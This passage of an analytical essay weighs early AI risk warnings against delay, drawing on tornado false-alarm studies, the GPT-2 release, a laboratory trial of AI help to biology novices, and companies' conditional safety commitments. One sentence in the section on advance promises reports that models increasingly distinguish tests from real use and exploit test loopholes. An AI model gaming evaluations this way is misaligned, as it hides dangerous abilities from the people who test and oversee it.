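Finally, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harm from postponing regulation often multiplies, whereas the burden of acting early tends to grow by steady amounts. If a harm starts at 1 and doubles every month, it reaches 64 after six months, while a safeguard that imposes a burden of 2 a month has imposed 12 in total. This is a good argument about harms that spread, such as harm from a tool that each user passes on to others. It is less convincing as a general rule, because a bad regulation can also become entrenched,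 and its burden may then grow as companies organise their work around it.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Researchers have used real tornado warnings to test whether false alarms lead people to ignore later ones, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

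A warning can be worth heeding even if it is usually false, because families lose little by spending half an hour in the basement. Such a high rate of false alarms therefore does not prove that forecasters warn too often. Similarly, a developer that delayed a release whenever the chance of danger was just over 20% would be wrong about four times in five and would still be following the rule.

Studies disagree about whether false alarms make people stop responding to warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, noted that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such effect. They interviewed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done, and the results were mixed. A county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, but it did predict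 whether they took protective action. It is hard to see how people could respond to a rate they didn't know, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of this.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm rate in their county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice more of the false ones. But few respondents had experienced accurate warnings, which made an effect of false alarms harder to detect. The false-alarm rate in their counties averaged about 87%, and about 30% of them lived where every recent warning had been false.

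Other evidence supports the fable. The economists Simmons and Sutter, whose work Lim and colleagues reviewed, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after accounting for the strength of the storm and the length of the warning. They measured the outcome that matters most but did not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing *False alarms and near misses* (2023), which covers many kinds of hazard, also reports that frequent false alarms make warnings less effective over time.

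Missed dangers also damage trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) studied both kinds of error in *False Alarms and Missed Events*. According to Lim and colleagues, the study found that each kind lowered people's trust in the weather service and their intention to respond next time. In 1976 the authorities evacuated people around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, but the feared eruption never came. People later judged the evacuation justified, according to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, whereas failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism.

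Together, the studies suggest that false alarms can make people respond less to later warnings, but not reliably and probably not by enough to make silence the safer policy. The studies apply only loosely to AI. A tornado warning is over within an hour or so, and everyone can see whether the tornado came, whereas a warning about AI misuse may stay unresolved for years. If the developer withholds the model, nobody may ever learn what would have happened. Unlike weather forecasters, AI companies also have something to sell and may gain publicity from a warning, so their audience has a reason to distrust them even before their first false alarm.

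OpenAI may have given something up when its CEO called for a slowdown in September 2026, since the company would delay its first public sale of shares, according to the headline of NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The delay makes the warning easier to believe, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

The most useful lesson from weather warnings is to give a probability. People trust and follow a warning more when it includes one, according to an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). "There is a 20% chance that criminals will use this model for large-scale fraud within a year" is a better warning than "this model is too dangerous to release", and it was not necessarily a mistake if nothing happens.

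### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

*Nature*'s editorial raised a different worry, that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms, or about benefits, or read nothing. All then rated various dangers.

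Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they still thought AI more likely to cause than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was a possible sign that existential risk had distracted them from present harms, but the result was on the edge of statistical significance after correction for testing many hypotheses. The difference disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

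This is fairly strong evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people worry less about other things. Critics can reply that they were worried about parliaments' limited time and foundations' limited money. A survey of individuals cannot show whether extinction takes up more than its share of either.

Warnings about extinction may instead move people too little. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, argued that such warnings had not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Someone who wants public support for a delay may therefore do better to warn about fraud than about extinction, as long as fraud is the real reason for the delay.

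### GPT-2 as a warning

Trainor and colleagues found that people define false alarms very differently. Some count a tornado that formed but missed their house as a false alarm. People also judge OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 by different standards, because OpenAI had made more than one claim.

OpenAI correctly predicted that people would use language models to produce propaganda, spam and fake posts, though the well-documented propaganda cases involve later and stronger models. It also feared that the full GPT-2 was already good enough to be dangerous. That was probably wrong, since OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019.

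Calling a failed warning "early" can be too generous, because a warning with no deadline can always come true later. OpenAI did not say when it expected the harm or what evidence would show that its fear was unfounded. Its critics were just as vague when they said the real risks were still far away. The first well-documented propaganda cases came about five years after the warning, which is a long time for a software product but not for a government that has to write a law.

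It is fairer to judge OpenAI by what it could have known in February 2019. Axios described the decision as the first known case of a major research organisation keeping AI work secret for safety reasons, so OpenAI had no earlier case to learn from. It also admitted it was unsure. But it expected others to copy the model, and it had no group of defenders ready to use the extra time. If the delay could avert only 5% of a loss of 20, it could save at most 1. If the delay itself caused a loss of 1, it would have had no net benefit even if the danger had been certain. The delay was therefore hard to justify as protection unless the loss it caused was very small.

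The warning was easier to defend than the delay, because it had fewer drawbacks and prompted useful research. It did leave some suspicion. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview seven years later, commentators immediately recalled GPT-2. Still, about 50 organisations took the new warning seriously enough to join Anthropic's programme.

### Biological weapons and the laboratory trial

Several companies gave a more cautious kind of warning in 2025. Bengio and colleagues reported that these companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 was one of these models. The companies did not claim to have shown that the danger was real.

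That summer the research organisation Active Site tested how much such models help in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published in February, reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

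The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

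| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Success rates researchers assumed in planning, core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success rates outside forecasters predicted, core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

Neither of the observed differences was statistically significant, though the group with AI had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. They decided on this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

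The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

Sceptics can fairly cite the trial against confident claims that the models of mid-2025 turned beginners into virologists. The forecasters, who included subject experts, had expected AI to more than double the success rate. Anyone who relied on their judgement, or on the models' high scores on written biology tests, would have overestimated the danger.

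But the trial does not refute the companies' decision. They had said that they could not rule out significant help, and the trial cannot rule it out either, because its interval reaches 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Failing to rule out a danger is not evidence that it exists, so the trial does not vindicate the companies either.

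Under the rule, the extra safeguards could be sensible either way, because blocking a narrow set of biology questions sacrifices far less than withholding a model. If the cost is 0.1 instead of 1, with *L* at 20 and *e* at 0.25, the danger has to be only 2% likely to justify the safeguards. The trial probably lowered a reasonable person's estimate of the danger, but not necessarily below 2%.

The trial's conditions also differed from the attack the companies feared. The participants worked in an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain dangerous materials, which made their task easier than an attacker's. But they were novices who had to stop after eight weeks, whereas an attacker might have a science degree and more time. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

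They were even more cautious about later models. Participants received GPT-5 only on day 28, and most of the work relied on older systems. A newer model that gave correct DNA sequences would remove one of the main obstacles, and users may become better at asking for help. The results appeared six months after the last session, and by then developers had replaced the models in the trial. The most realistic test was therefore too slow to guide a release, which is an example of the evidence dilemma.

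### Promising in advance what to do

Conditional commitments are a possible way out of the dilemma. A developer states in advance that if a test gives a certain result, it will take a certain step, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release. It can then act on evidence from tests without waiting for people to be harmed. The safety frameworks contain many promises of this kind, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

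Such a promise can also help people who disagree about *p*, if the test is good. Suppose a good test flags 80% of dangerous models, a weak test flags 40%, and both wrongly flag 10% of harmless models. The table shows how likely two people should think the danger is after seeing the test result, if they started at 5% and 40%.

| Test result | Started at 5% | Started at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Good test, positive | 30% | 84% |
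| Good test, negative | 1% | 13% |
| Weak test, positive | 17% | 73% |
| Weak test, negative | 3% | 31% |

If a delay requires at least a 20% chance of danger, both people would delay after a positive result on the good test and release after a negative one. The weak test would change neither person's decision.

AI developers' tests may be getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues reported that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In the biology trial, by contrast, high scores on written questions overstated how much a model would help a novice with laboratory work. A promise that depends on quick tests may therefore take effect too late or unnecessarily, and one that depends on laboratory trials will usually take effect too late.

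Developers can partly solve this by promising to act unless their tests rule out danger, rather than only if a test shows it. Weak tests then lead to caution instead of release. The companies did this with biology in 2025, and OpenAI did it with Astra's hacking ability in August 2026. But no test can rule out every danger, so a company also has to say how much doubt it will accept. If it took the promise literally, it might never release anything.

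A company can also rewrite its promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it replaced its 2023 commitment to pause with a narrower one that depends largely on its competitors.

The rule gives some support to Anthropic's reasoning. If a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, a pause averts little of the loss, so *e* is small and the pause may not be worthwhile.

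But the new promise is much harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on competitors' models and safety measures, which Anthropic itself may know little about. The old condition concerned Anthropic's own models and safeguards. The new promise also covers only automated AI research, so Anthropic no longer promises to pause over a model that would help someone make a biological weapon.

The change shows a general weakness of voluntary commitments. They matter most when they are hardest to keep, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to revise them. A company could limit this problem by promising that any weaker rule will take effect only after six months and will not apply to models it has already begun to test. It could still break this promise, but everyone could see that it had.
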